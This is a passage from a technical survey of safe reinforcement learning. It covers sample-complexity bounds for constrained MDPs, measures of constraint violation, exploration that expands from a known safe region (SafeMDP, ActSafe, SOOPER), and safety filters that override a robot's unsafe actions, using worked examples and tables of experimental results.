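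For the full proof, Vaswani and colleagues constructed $SA+1$ problems with the same layout, rewards and costs. One is a reference problem, and each of the others changes a single probability, for one action in one state. To succeed on all of them, an algorithm must try every action in every state often enough to detect the change. Liu and colleagues extend this lower bound to agents that learn by acting, without a simulator. If such an agent could beat the bound, running it inside a simulator would also beat the bound, which is impossible.

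A designer can avoid the extra episodes by accepting a lower return. With a budget of 25, $H=100$, $\zeta=20$ and $\varepsilon=1$, a relaxed learner whose budget is set to 24 produces a policy that stays within 25, in the same number of episodes as before. By the mixture argument, lowering the budget by one unit reduces the best return by at most 5, and the tolerance can reduce it by one more. The policy may earn 6 units less than the optimum instead of 1. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to one sixth would bring the shortfall back to 1 but take 36 times as many episodes, which is the same order as the ratio of 25 in the table. The extra episodes are therefore needed for a policy that both complies and is nearly optimal.

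Setting the margin requires knowing $\zeta$, which the algorithm from Liu and colleagues takes as an input. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner with a simulator can estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of two, using a number of samples of no higher order than the main task needs.

### What the bounds assume

The theorems apply to problems with a finite list of states, where a learner can visit each one repeatedly and count what happens. Even a small problem, such as a grid of 100 squares with four moves, 100 steps per episode and $\varepsilon=1$, gives 400 million episodes under relaxed feasibility and 10 billion under strict feasibility with $\zeta=20$. These figures leave out constants and describe the worst case, so they are not forecasts of training time. The ratio between them is more informative, but it too applies to the hardest problems of a given size, and a particular task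 may be much easier.

A Safety Gym robot has continuous positions and speeds, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state. Its neural network therefore has to generalize from one state to similar ones, a case that Liu and colleagues leave to future work. The slow learning of agents like Doggo may have the same cause as the delay in the theorems, but the theorems are not evidence that it does.

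Both papers also assume that the learner already knows the reward and cost of every action in every state, so it has to learn only where its actions lead. Liu and colleagues say their results extend easily to unknown rewards and costs, and Vaswani and colleagues note that these are easier to learn than where actions lead.

A more important assumption for exploration is that the learner may try any action. The algorithm from Liu and colleagues adds a bonus to the reward of actions it has rarely tried and subtracts a bonus from their cost. This makes unfamiliar actions look more rewarding and safer than the data suggest, so the learner tries them. With an average budget of 0.25 and a small enough tolerance, such a learner would take the short route in the introduction's example, see the bridge and learn to use it. In these theorems, a learner never permanently misses a behaviour that matters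 to its return because it can explore unsafe actions. The result would not hold if those actions were banned.

### When training itself has to comply

The simulator learner of 2022 samples every action in every state equally often, including the most dangerous ones. This does no harm in a simulator, and its strict guarantee covers only the policy it returns. An agent that learns by acting incurs real costs along the way. Liu and colleagues bound the total excess over $K$ episodes. Apart from an error that extra computation can make small, their bound under strict feasibility has the form

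$$\max\left(0,\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-d\bigr)\right)\;\lesssim\;\max\left(0,\;\sqrt{SAH^3K}-K\Delta\right).$$

The square root term accounts for the excess cost from mistakes, which become rarer as the agent learns. The other term is the saving from aiming below the budget, and it grows by $\Delta$ every episode. The saving equals the excess cost after $SAH^3/\Delta^2$ episodes. This is $4SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, which matches the strict sample complexity up to a constant factor.

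The policy the algorithm returns picks one of its $K$ training policies at random for each episode, so its expected cost is the average of theirs. This average meets the budget once the later, cautious episodes have offset the early ones that exceeded it. Much of the long training time under strict feasibility therefore goes to offsetting earlier violations.

In the grid example with $\zeta=20$, the bound allows an average excess of about 20 per episode over the first million episodes, and about 2 over the first 100 million. An agent could be unsafe at every step of the first 40,000 episodes without violating the bound. A relaxed learner never makes up for its excess, because it aims for half a tolerance above the budget throughout.

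Balancing a constraint violation in one episode with extra caution in another helps only if the caution offsets the harm. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that it often can't. For example, driving too carefully tomorrow does not undo a crash today.

For the two-route agent with the swinging multiplier, each short trip exceeds the budget by 0.75 and the three long ones that follow each stay 0.25 below it, so the total is exactly zero. A stricter measure, like the one in CRAX, counts only the excesses:

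$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-d\bigr).$$

By this measure, the agent accumulates 187.5 units of violation in every 1,000 episodes, however long it trains.

Müller and colleagues damped the swings by adding two terms to the multiplier method, one that rewards randomness in the policy and one that discourages large multipliers. They proved that the average violation and the average shortfall in reward then both go to zero, even without offsetting. Their version achieved this in small simulations, while the ordinary method did not.

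The guaranteed progress can be extremely slow, though. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, list the 2024 bound on total violation as growing like $K^{0.93}$, which is close to no improvement. The table shows how different growth rates affect the average.

| Growth of the bound on the total | Episodes needed to halve the bound on the average |
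|---|---|
| Constant | 2 times as many |
| $K^{1/2}$ | 4 times as many |
| $K^{5/6}$ | 64 times as many |
| $K^{0.93}$ | about 20,000 times as many |

Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, keeps the total violation constant up to logarithmic factors by changing the safety margin over time. The margin starts wide, when the agent knows little, and narrows as its estimates improve. It narrows slowly enough to always cover the remaining error, so the algorithm does not rely on later caution to offset earlier violations. However, the bound on the total shortfall in reward grows as $K^{5/6}$. Halving the resulting bound on the average shortfall takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with 4 times for methods with a total bound of $K^{1/2}$.

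That comparison may overstate how much compliance slows learning during training. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, had already proved $K^{1/2}$ bounds on both reward and violation in which good episodes cannot offset bad ones. Their algorithm, however, needs heavy computation and a known safe policy. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) obtained the $K^{1/2}$ bound on reward with a more practical type of algorithm. Zuo and colleagues also cite a method with nearly constant violation and a $K^{1/2}$ bound on reward, but its reward bound lets good episodes offset bad ones. They describe their rates as the best balance within their framework, which leaves open whether another approach could learn faster with equally little violation.

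A nearly constant total violation can still include serious violations early in learning. FlexDOME starts by choosing every action with equal probability, and nothing guarantees that this policy satisfies the constraint. To comply from the first episode, a learner needs some prior knowledge of what is safe, as do methods that forbid unsafe events throughout learning.

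## Exploration that expands from a known safe region

Several methods start from a small region, or a small set of policies, that a designer already trusts to be safe. The agent gathers data there, works out what else is safe, and extends its range step by step.

### The requirement to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) treats an action as safe if the agent can still return to where it started. The guarantees of most exploration algorithms at the time assumed that an agent could reach any state from any other, and so could eventually undo any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash or a rover that can get stuck at the bottom of a crater.

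Their definition requires that an agent recalled at a random moment can reach its home state with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Suppose a rover knows that one of two tracks leads home and the other into a pit, but not which is which. A way home exists, but any plan the rover picks has an even chance of failing. At a safety level of 0.9, it must not go anywhere that leaves those tracks as its only way back.

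Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. In one of their grid experiments, this condition overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two, so the agent was more cautious than necessary.

They also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars for 15,000 steps and measured how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain.

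| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Even the rover with the strictest safety requirement learned more than twice as much, so the constraint helped exploration here. But among the constrained rovers, the one allowed a 30 per cent risk of not returning learned nearly five times as much as the one allowed 2 per cent. These figures come from a single map, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

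The return requirement also rules out good actions that cannot be undone. A rover would have to stay out of a valley with excellent rock samples and no way back up, even if it knew the valley was harmless, because the requirement considers only whether the rover can return. Lowering the safety level doesn't solve the problem, since it would also allow an equally large risk of falling into a pit. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their framework could instead limit the probability of leaving a safe set of states. That would allow the descent, but someone would have to define the set in advance.

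There is still a good reason to require that an agent be able to return while it explores: a rover stuck in the valley can't explore anywhere else, even if it is safe there. The requirement is easier to defend when the agent gets only one run than when somebody resets it after each episode.

### Growing the safe set

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the return requirement with a way to judge places the agent has never visited. In their algorithm, SafeMDP, each state $s$ has a safety score $g(s)$, and the agent must never enter a state whose score is below a threshold $h$. The agent knows where each action leads but not the scores. The sample-complexity theorems instead assume that the learner knows the costs but not where actions lead.

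The agent can judge unvisited states because the score changes gradually. It knows a Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the most the score can change per unit of distance. It also fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every state. Write $l(s')$ for the lower end of the likely range of scores at a state $s'$. The agent may certify another state $s$ as safe if

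$$l(s')-L\cdot\operatorname{dist}(s,s')\ge h .$$

Each round has five steps:

1. Starting from the states already known to be safe, the agent uses this rule to certify others.
2. It keeps only those that it can enter from its previous safe set and leave again, returning to that set through certified states.
3. Among these, it looks for states where a favourable measurement would certify something new.
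4. It travels to the most uncertain of them by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement.
5. It updates its estimates and repeats, until no such state has an uncertainty above a chosen tolerance.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds every state it can safely reach, up to the tolerance. The agent needs a finite number of measurements, and fewer when the score varies smoothly.

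In a test on a 120 by 70 metre map of Mars, SafeMDP guided a rover that had to avoid slopes above 30 degrees. It explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe move. Without the return requirement, it soon got stuck. Without step 3, it was still safe but covered only a small part of that area in the same time, so choosing informative places to visit matters a good deal even when two agents obey the same safety rule.

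But the proof does not fully explain the clean record. Turchetta and colleagues used much narrower margins of error than their theorem requires, because the theoretical ones would have made the rover very cautious. Their margins were about 1.4 standard deviations wide on each side, and a normally distributed value falls below such a range about 8 per cent of the time. They partly compensated by setting the slope limit at 25 degrees instead of 30. They also tuned the model's settings to get both safety and good coverage, which a real rover could not do by trial and error.

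Computing time can also limit exploration, since the time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a local weighted average that takes the same time to update however much data the agent has. They report finding nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian-process method, in a fraction of the time and without a violation, so the earlier method had missed states that an agent could safely find. Because the new estimator averages measurements within a fixed radius, its margin of error always includes $L$ times that radius, no matter how many measurements the agent takes.

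### A valuable region behind an unsafe strip

Suppose a rover moves one square at a time on a grid with eight columns. Every square in a column has the same safety score, and a score below 0 is unsafe. The rover starts in column 1, measures scores exactly, and can rely on the score changing by at most 2 between adjacent squares. Rock samples are worth 1 each in columns 1 to 4 and 10 each in columns 6 to 8.

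| Column | True score | Lowest possible score, judging from the column to its left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | – | Known to be safe |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Certified and visited |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 | Certified and visited |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | Certified and visited |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | Never certified |
| 6 to 8 | 1, 3, 3 | No measurement to judge from | Never reached |

The rover stops at column 4. Measuring that column a million times would give a score of 1 each time, and column 5 could still have a score of −1. The rover also can't certify column 6 as safe from a distance, because any measurement good enough to certify a square across the strip would also certify the unsafe squares in between, which are closer.

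SafeMDP's guarantee holds in this example. The rover has found everything it can reach by safe steps, and a planner using its map can collect the best samples in columns 1 to 4, but those samples are worth a tenth as much as the ones across the strip.

If the ban on unsafe squares is permanent, this lowers the final reward, because even a rover with a complete map could not cross the strip.

If one square in column 5 instead had a score of 0.5, it would be a safe gap, and a rover with a complete map could drive through it to collect the valuable samples without entering an unsafe square. The learner would still stop at column 4 and never find this route, because a score of 1 there can't rule out −1 in the gap. It would need a score of at least 2 next to the gap to certify that the gap is safe.

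More measurements of the same kind would not help here either. The rover needs a different kind of information, such as a camera that can measure column 5 from column 4, or a second starting point across the strip. A learner with a cost budget could also find the far side by taking an unsafe step into the strip.

### Expanding a set of policies

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has no finite list of states to certify, so *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) certifies policies instead. Its agent, ActSafe, learns a model of how its actions change the state and keeps track of every version of the model that fits the data. It may use a policy only if the predicted cost is within budget under all of them. For example, if the budget is 25 and the plausible models predict costs of 12, 18 and 31, the agent may not run the policy until new data rule out the third model.

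ActSafe first explores for a fixed number of episodes, ignoring reward. In each one it chooses the permitted policy whose outcome is most uncertain, because data from that policy will narrow the range of plausible models the most. It then maximizes reward among the policies it can certify as safe.

The guarantee requires smooth dynamics, random noise of a known kind, a model with accurate uncertainty estimates, and at least one policy known to be safe. It also assumes that the reward and cost functions are known. If these conditions hold, then with high probability every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the budget. This still allows individual accidents unless the budget is zero. The final policy is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach in a given number of expansions, so a better policy outside that set can remain undiscovered, as in the grid.

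Learning can be very slow under the theorem's guarantee. The upper bound on the number of exploratory episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. Practical agents may need far fewer episodes.

On two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, As and colleagues could follow the theory closely. ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version of ActSafe that relied on its best estimate instead of the worst plausible model incurred costs, and so did OPAX, an exploration method with no safety constraint. Both ended up with more reward than ActSafe.

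For Safety Gym tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the exact calculations with neural networks. They also gave every agent 200,000 steps of practice, about 200 episodes of the usual length, without penalizing unsafe behavior. After that, ActSafe had far fewer violations than LAMBDA, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag variant and CPO, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The result shows that an agent can learn quite safely after some unrestricted practice, but not that a neural network can learn safely from nothing, which As and colleagues call impractical.

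Deliberate exploration made a large difference when reward was hard to find. In three Safety Gym tasks that gave no reward for partial progress, ActSafe did much better than an otherwise similar agent that pursued only reward, and exceeded the budget once. In a sparse-reward version of the cart-and-pole task, ActSafe also did better than an agent that initially chose actions at random, even though the random agent could explore unsafe states. A poor result from a cautious agent may therefore be due to undirected exploration as much as to the constraint.

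### Starting from a cautious policy

In robotics, a designer often has a controller that works safely but not very well. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a controller, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, as a fallback. The agent, SOOPER, tries its own policy and switches to the fallback before it uses up its safety budget.

At each step $t$, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of what will follow. It may take its proposed action $a_t$ only if

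$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost already incurred, and $Q_c$ is the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy. Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has already incurred 15, and we ignore discounting. The agent can take an action with a predicted future cost of 8. If the prediction is 12, the fallback policy takes over.

The agent also practises inside its learned model, where an episode ends when the fallback would take over. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from that point, so it has a reason to avoid a handover only when it can earn more by itself. A bonus for uncertain situations encourages it to gather data that will make the cost predictions less pessimistic, while still pursuing the task. ActSafe, by contrast, ignores reward throughout its first phase.

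Wendl and colleagues proved that every episode's policy has an expected cost within the budget, with high probability, and that the average shortfall in reward relative to the constrained optimum shrinks to zero. This is a stronger result than ActSafe's, which compares only with the best policy in a reachable set. But it also needs a stronger starting assumption, that the fallback can take over safely anywhere along the best policy's path, including places the fallback would never have visited by itself. Otherwise, the fallback would keep interrupting the best policy.

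The experiments compared SOOPER with three other agents on five simulated tasks, including Safety Gym tasks and a race car. All the agents started from the same fallback policies, which came from simulators with slightly wrong physics. One of the other agents, SAILR, also hands over to a backup policy, while CRPO and a multiplier method are ordinary constrained learners. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks and did at least as well as any other agent that also stayed within budget. Because that comparison leaves out agents that broke the constraint, it doesn't show how much reward SOOPER gave up by being cautious.

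SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and met the safety constraint throughout. This is good evidence that a robot can improve substantially without exceeding its safety budget, at least on a short task with a competent starting policy.

Both agents may still be too cautious. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, methods such as ActSafe and SOOPER often tighten their constraints excessively to allow for uncertainty. The paper proposes checking each policy against a finite sample of plausible models instead of searching for the worst one. The formal guarantee can require many samples, although the paper reports that far fewer were enough in practice.

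### Where expansion stops

Each expansion gives the agent more data, which may permit another expansion. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) shows where this process ends.

They describe the agent's knowledge as an uncertain model, which lists the possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which the agent can keep within its constraints forever, whichever of the possible outcomes occurs. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

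1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the present model.
2. It explores that zone completely, replaces each list there with the true outcome, and removes any outcomes elsewhere that would violate the Lipschitz assumption.

Exploration reaches an equilibrium when the agent can learn nothing more about what lies outside the zone from data collected inside it, and its model permits no larger zone. To expand further, the agent would need to know more about how smoothly the environment behaves. Yang and colleagues add that safe regions may be disconnected, and that exploration will probably stay in the region where it began unless someone restarts it in another.

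A feasible zone doesn't have to include a way back. It could include the harmless valley, because a rover can stay there safely forever. This definition avoids the main objection to the return requirement. It suits the paper's setting, where a designer can start the agent in any state, so a one-way trip doesn't end exploration.

Where expansion stops can depend sharply on the information the agent starts with. In one experiment, the agent controlled the position and speed of a simple moving object. The true Lipschitz constant was 1.73, and the agent began with an exact model of a small area around the centre.

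| Setting | Rounds before stopping | Share of the true maximum zone explored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct constant, 1.73 | 8 | 100 |
| Constant set to 1.90 | 10 | 100 |
| Constant set to 2.00 | 2 | 1.08 |
| Constant set to 2.50 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Correct constant, smaller area known exactly | 2 | 0.44 |
| Correct constant, no area known exactly | 1 | 0.04 |

Overestimating the constant by 10 per cent only delayed the agent by two rounds, but overestimating it by 16 per cent permanently kept it out of nearly 99 per cent of the zone. This is probably because each expansion makes the next one easier, so an agent that can't make the first few can't reach the later ones.

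On a pendulum task, the agent stopped after exploring 52 per cent of the maximum zone even with the correct constant, and a vaguer initial model reduced this to 10 per cent. Yang and colleagues use an approximation because removing every impossible outcome is computationally hard, which may explain part of the shortfall. Their agents did not violate a constraint in any of these experiments, so counting violations would not have distinguished an agent that explored the whole zone from one that barely explored.

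### What the agent has to know in advance

The methods need different kinds of prior knowledge, and errors in it can make an agent either unsafe or too cautious.

| Method | Needed at the start | If the knowledge is too optimistic | If it is too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Probabilities for what the environment may be like | The real chance of getting home is below the safety level | The agent avoids places it could safely leave |
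| SafeMDP | Safe starting states, where actions lead, how smoothly safety varies | The agent certifies an unsafe state | It stops before reaching safe states |
| ActSafe | A safe starting policy and a model with accurate margins of error | A policy may exceed the budget | Good policies stay forbidden |
| SOOPER | A safe fallback policy and a model with accurate margins of error | The fallback takes over too late, or is itself unsafe | The fallback takes over too often |
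| Yang and colleagues | A list of outcomes that includes the true one, and a Lipschitz constant | The agent rules out an outcome that then occurs | Expansion ends early |

Designers are more likely to notice optimistic errors, because those can cause accidents. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a Lipschitz constant that is too high and lowering it until exploration makes reasonable progress, but never below the true value. However, a designer who doesn't know the true value may discover that the estimate is too low only after an accident. Data from the real system can help with the estimate, but data from inside the safe set may miss a sharper change just outside it.

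The prior knowledge often comes from less restricted exploration done elsewhere. ActSafe's neural networks needed training without a safety penalty, and SOOPER's fallback policies came from simulators or recorded data. In one Safety Gym experiment, the recorded data contained 2 million steps. Safety filters usually require even more preparation, because someone must work out the safe set first. A simulator can supply this knowledge only if it reproduces the dangers of the real task.

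## Safety filters that override unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to failure. The agent can then use an ordinary learning algorithm that has no safety measures of its own. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with an ideal filter, an agent can eventually do as well as the best policy that is always safe. The theorem is a strong argument that restricting exploration need not lower the agent's final performance.

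### States from which failure is unavoidable

The designer first defines a failure set, the states the agent must never enter. In one experiment, a robot car fails if it comes within 2 cm of a pillar or wall.

Failure can become unavoidable before the agent enters the failure set. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from a wall, it can no longer avoid crashing. Oh and colleagues therefore use the largest safe set, $\Omega^*$, which contains all the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, whatever chance events occur. An action is safe in state $s$ if every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ denotes the set of these actions.

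A perfect filter $\phi$ turns each proposed action $a$ into an executed action $\phi(s,a)$ and meets two conditions:

1. The executed action is always safe.
2. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a car heading towards a wall needs 10 metres to stop and covers 1 metre between decisions. At 12 metres from the wall, the filter lets the car keep its speed, because it will still have 11 metres left at the next decision. At 10.5 metres, keeping its speed would leave it with 9.5, so the filter brakes. The filter therefore prevents crashes without braking earlier than it has to.

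### Why a perfect filter removes nothing useful

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered decision process, the agent may propose anything, but only safe actions have any effect. Their theorem has three parts:

1. **Safe learning.** The agent never leaves $\Omega^*$ during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered one, provided that it still explores enough.
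3. **Optimality.** If a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

The first part follows from the filter's definition, and the second holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process. The third depends on an equality. Let $V(s)$ be the best return available from state $s$. In the filtered process it satisfies

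$$V(s)=\sup_{a\in\mathcal A}\Bigl\{r\bigl(s,\phi(s,a)\bigr)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

For a planner that knows which actions are safe and chooses only among those, it satisfies

$$V(s)=\sup_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Bigl\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[V(s')\mid s,a\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

As $a$ runs through every possible proposal, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe actions, so the two right-hand sides are equal. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal at each state in $\Omega^*$.

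Suppose an agent has two safe actions worth 3 and 6, and an unsafe one that would be worth 9 without the filter. If the filter replaces the unsafe action with the first safe one, the agent sees values of 3, 6 and 3, and learns to choose the action worth 6, which is also the best safe choice. The result is the same whichever safe action the filter substitutes.

The theorem does not help the agent in the introduction that never saw the bridge, because the convergence part assumes that the learner tries enough of the permitted actions. A perfect filter would let this agent cross, but the agent would never propose crossing.

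A filter can delay discovery even when the learner can propose every action. Suppose a robot chooses among four moves at random. A route across a hazard takes three consecutive correct moves, while a safe route to the same place takes ten. The robot would complete the hazardous route about once in 64 attempts and the safe route about once in a million. An unfiltered robot would soon discover what is beyond the hazard, which might give it a reason to look for the safe route. The filtered robot would eventually get there too, but its training might end first, and Oh and colleagues do not prove any results about the speed of learning.

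### The best safe policy and the best policy

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best policy that never fails. In the original two-route example, which has no bridge, a perfect filter would lead the agent to take the long route for a return of 6, although it could earn 10 without the ban. The theorem shows only that the filter need not add to this loss, which the ban itself causes.

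*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured both effects on a simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight, but its position limits were 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would break them. The highest possible return was 250. The table compares agents that trained without a filter, some of them with a penalty for each violation, and agents that trained with a filter and a penalty proportional to the square of each correction.

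| Training | Return when tested with the filter | Return when tested without it | Training steps in violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22 |

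The best return was 229.0 without a filter and 214.1 with one, about 7 per cent lower. The position limits made some of this loss unavoidable. Among agents tested with the filter, those also trained with it did slightly better, although the differences were no larger than the spread in each result, about 14 to 17 points. The few violations during filtered training occurred because the filter treated the limits as slightly flexible.

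The drone scored 214.1 with the filter but only 31.2 without it. It had learned to rely on corrections, which is why the theorem requires the same filter after training. With a larger correction penalty, the drone learned to fly as well on average without the filter as with it, but it still broke the limits when unfiltered.

Drones trained with the filter passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than with ordinary training. However, each step took about five times as long, so they needed roughly twice the computing time. On a real drone, where flight time is expensive and crashes do damage, the saving in steps would matter more.

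### The experiments with a robot car

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem with the Car robot from Safety-Gymnasium. In their Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target among four fixed pillars inside a square wall. In their Circle task, it earns reward for driving quickly along a circle without crossing the surrounding wall. The usual Safety-Gymnasium tasks allow some accidents, but in these a single collision or wall crossing counts as a failure.

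Computing a perfect filter exactly becomes impractical beyond about six state variables, and the car's observations have 40 in one task and 72 in the other. Oh and colleagues instead trained a neural network for 2 million steps to avoid failure, which gave them a fallback policy and an estimate of how safe each state is. They built two filters from it:

- The value-based filter calls the fallback when the estimated safety is too low. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations.
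- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It permits the action only if the car can come almost to a stop without failing.

Oh and colleagues trained the agents with the filter using soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm to which SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier. They compared these agents with CPO and with SAC without a filter, using five seeds, with 100,000 training steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

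The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, because its estimates were imperfect, but fewer than either unfiltered method. In Goal, both filtered agents matched the final return of unfiltered SAC and learned at about the same speed. In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others and finished with a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter prevents more wasted experience in Circle than in Goal, because an inexperienced car driving fast around the circle often touches the wall.

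The Circle result is evidence that a filter can help an agent find a better policy. Unfiltered SAC stopped improving at a lower return than the filtered agent reached, so a better safe policy existed. The value-based filter enforced the same rule but did not produce this gain, so the filter's design also mattered.

Two features of the comparison favour the filtered agents. First, each violation ended the unfiltered SAC agent's episode, so it lost the reward it could have earned afterwards. Matching its return therefore does not show that a filtered agent can match one that continues after a crash, as the unconstrained agents in Safety Gym could. Second, the training runs were very short for CPO, which used at least 50,000 steps for each update in the 2017 experiments. With longer training, CPO caught up in Goal, but in Circle it remained below the agent with the rollout-based filter.

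The step counts also leave out the filter's own training, which took 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the Goal agent used and 13 times as many as the Circle agent used. The figure of zero violations covers only the task training, and the filter's network presumably had many collisions in simulation while learning to avoid them from scratch. A designer can reuse the filter for many tasks, because it doesn't depend on the reward and remains valid while the robot's dynamics and the failure set stay the same.

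### How an over-cautious filter closes a route

The rollout-based filter is safe, but it also blocks some safe actions. It blocks an action if the car could then avoid a collision only by a manoeuvre that the fallback has not learned. This keeps the agent in a smaller set than $\Omega^*$. The proof then guarantees at most the best return available inside that set, which may be much lower than the best return in $\Omega^*$.

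Suppose a delivery robot 60 cm wide works in a room where the only way to the far side is a 100 cm gap between two pillars. Parcels on the near side are worth at most 2 per episode, and those on the far side are worth 10. The robot steers accurately enough to pass without touching the pillars, but the designer isn't sure of this and sets the filter to keep it some distance from each one.

| Required distance from each pillar | Width available to the robot's centre | Best return |
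|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 40 cm | 10 |
| 10 cm | 20 cm | 10 |
| 19 cm | 2 cm | 10 |
| 21 cm | None | 2 |

Increasing the distance from 0 to 19 cm doesn't change the best possible return, though it may make the gap harder to find. Increasing it to 21 cm cuts the best possible return by four fifths. The robot then learns the best policy its filter permits. As with the agent that never saw the bridge, its training record is clean and doesn't show the lost return.

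Practical filters can be too cautious for several reasons. The filter on the drone predicts 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead and permits an action only if the drone can reach a known safe region in that time. It also allows for errors in its model of the drone. For flights with a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found errors as large as 0.127 but designed the filter for 0.052, because the largest values were outliers. Designing for the largest error would have made the filter more cautious, but the filter they used doesn't guarantee safety when an outlier occurs.

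*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* describes hand-designed filters as usually too cautious, and warns that an agent may be unable to complete any task in the small area that remains. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a similar point about individual actions. If a checking method can verify only a few safe actions in each state, the agent cannot compare enough actions to find the best one.

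One response is to measure how often a filter intervenes unnecessarily. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tests a proposed action by sampling sequences of later actions and checking whether the system could stay safe. It should override the action only when a safe continuation is unlikely to exist. More samples help most when safe continuations are rare. If one sequence in a hundred is safe, the chance of finding no safe sequence is 37 per cent with 100 independent samples and less than 1 per cent with 500.

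### Fixed surroundings and a safe start

The theorem also assumes that the environment's rules don't change. On a wet floor, the brakes in the earlier example might slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second each second, doubling its stopping distance to 20 metres. A filter designed for a dry floor would let the car travel at 10 metres per second when it is 15 metres from a wall, and no later correction could prevent the crash. If the floor became less slippery, the filter would still be safe but brake too early. This assumption matters more for open-ended curricula than for a single task, because they repeatedly change tasks and surroundings.

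Random events must be limited too. If a gust of wind could be arbitrarily strong, every action would have some chance of causing a crash, and $\Omega^*$ might be empty. Engineers usually assume a maximum disturbance, and the guarantee holds only while disturbances do not exceed it.

Finally, every training episode has to start in $\Omega^*$. Oh and colleagues prove that no fixed policy is guaranteed to avoid failure from any state outside it. Starting outside the failure set is not enough, since the car could start 8 metres from the wall at full speed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues drew starting states at random and kept only those from which their filter could find a safe plan, which significantly improved the speed of learning and the final return. Choosing starting states this way is easy in a simulator, but in a workshop someone has to put the robot back in a safe position.

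### When different proposals have the same result

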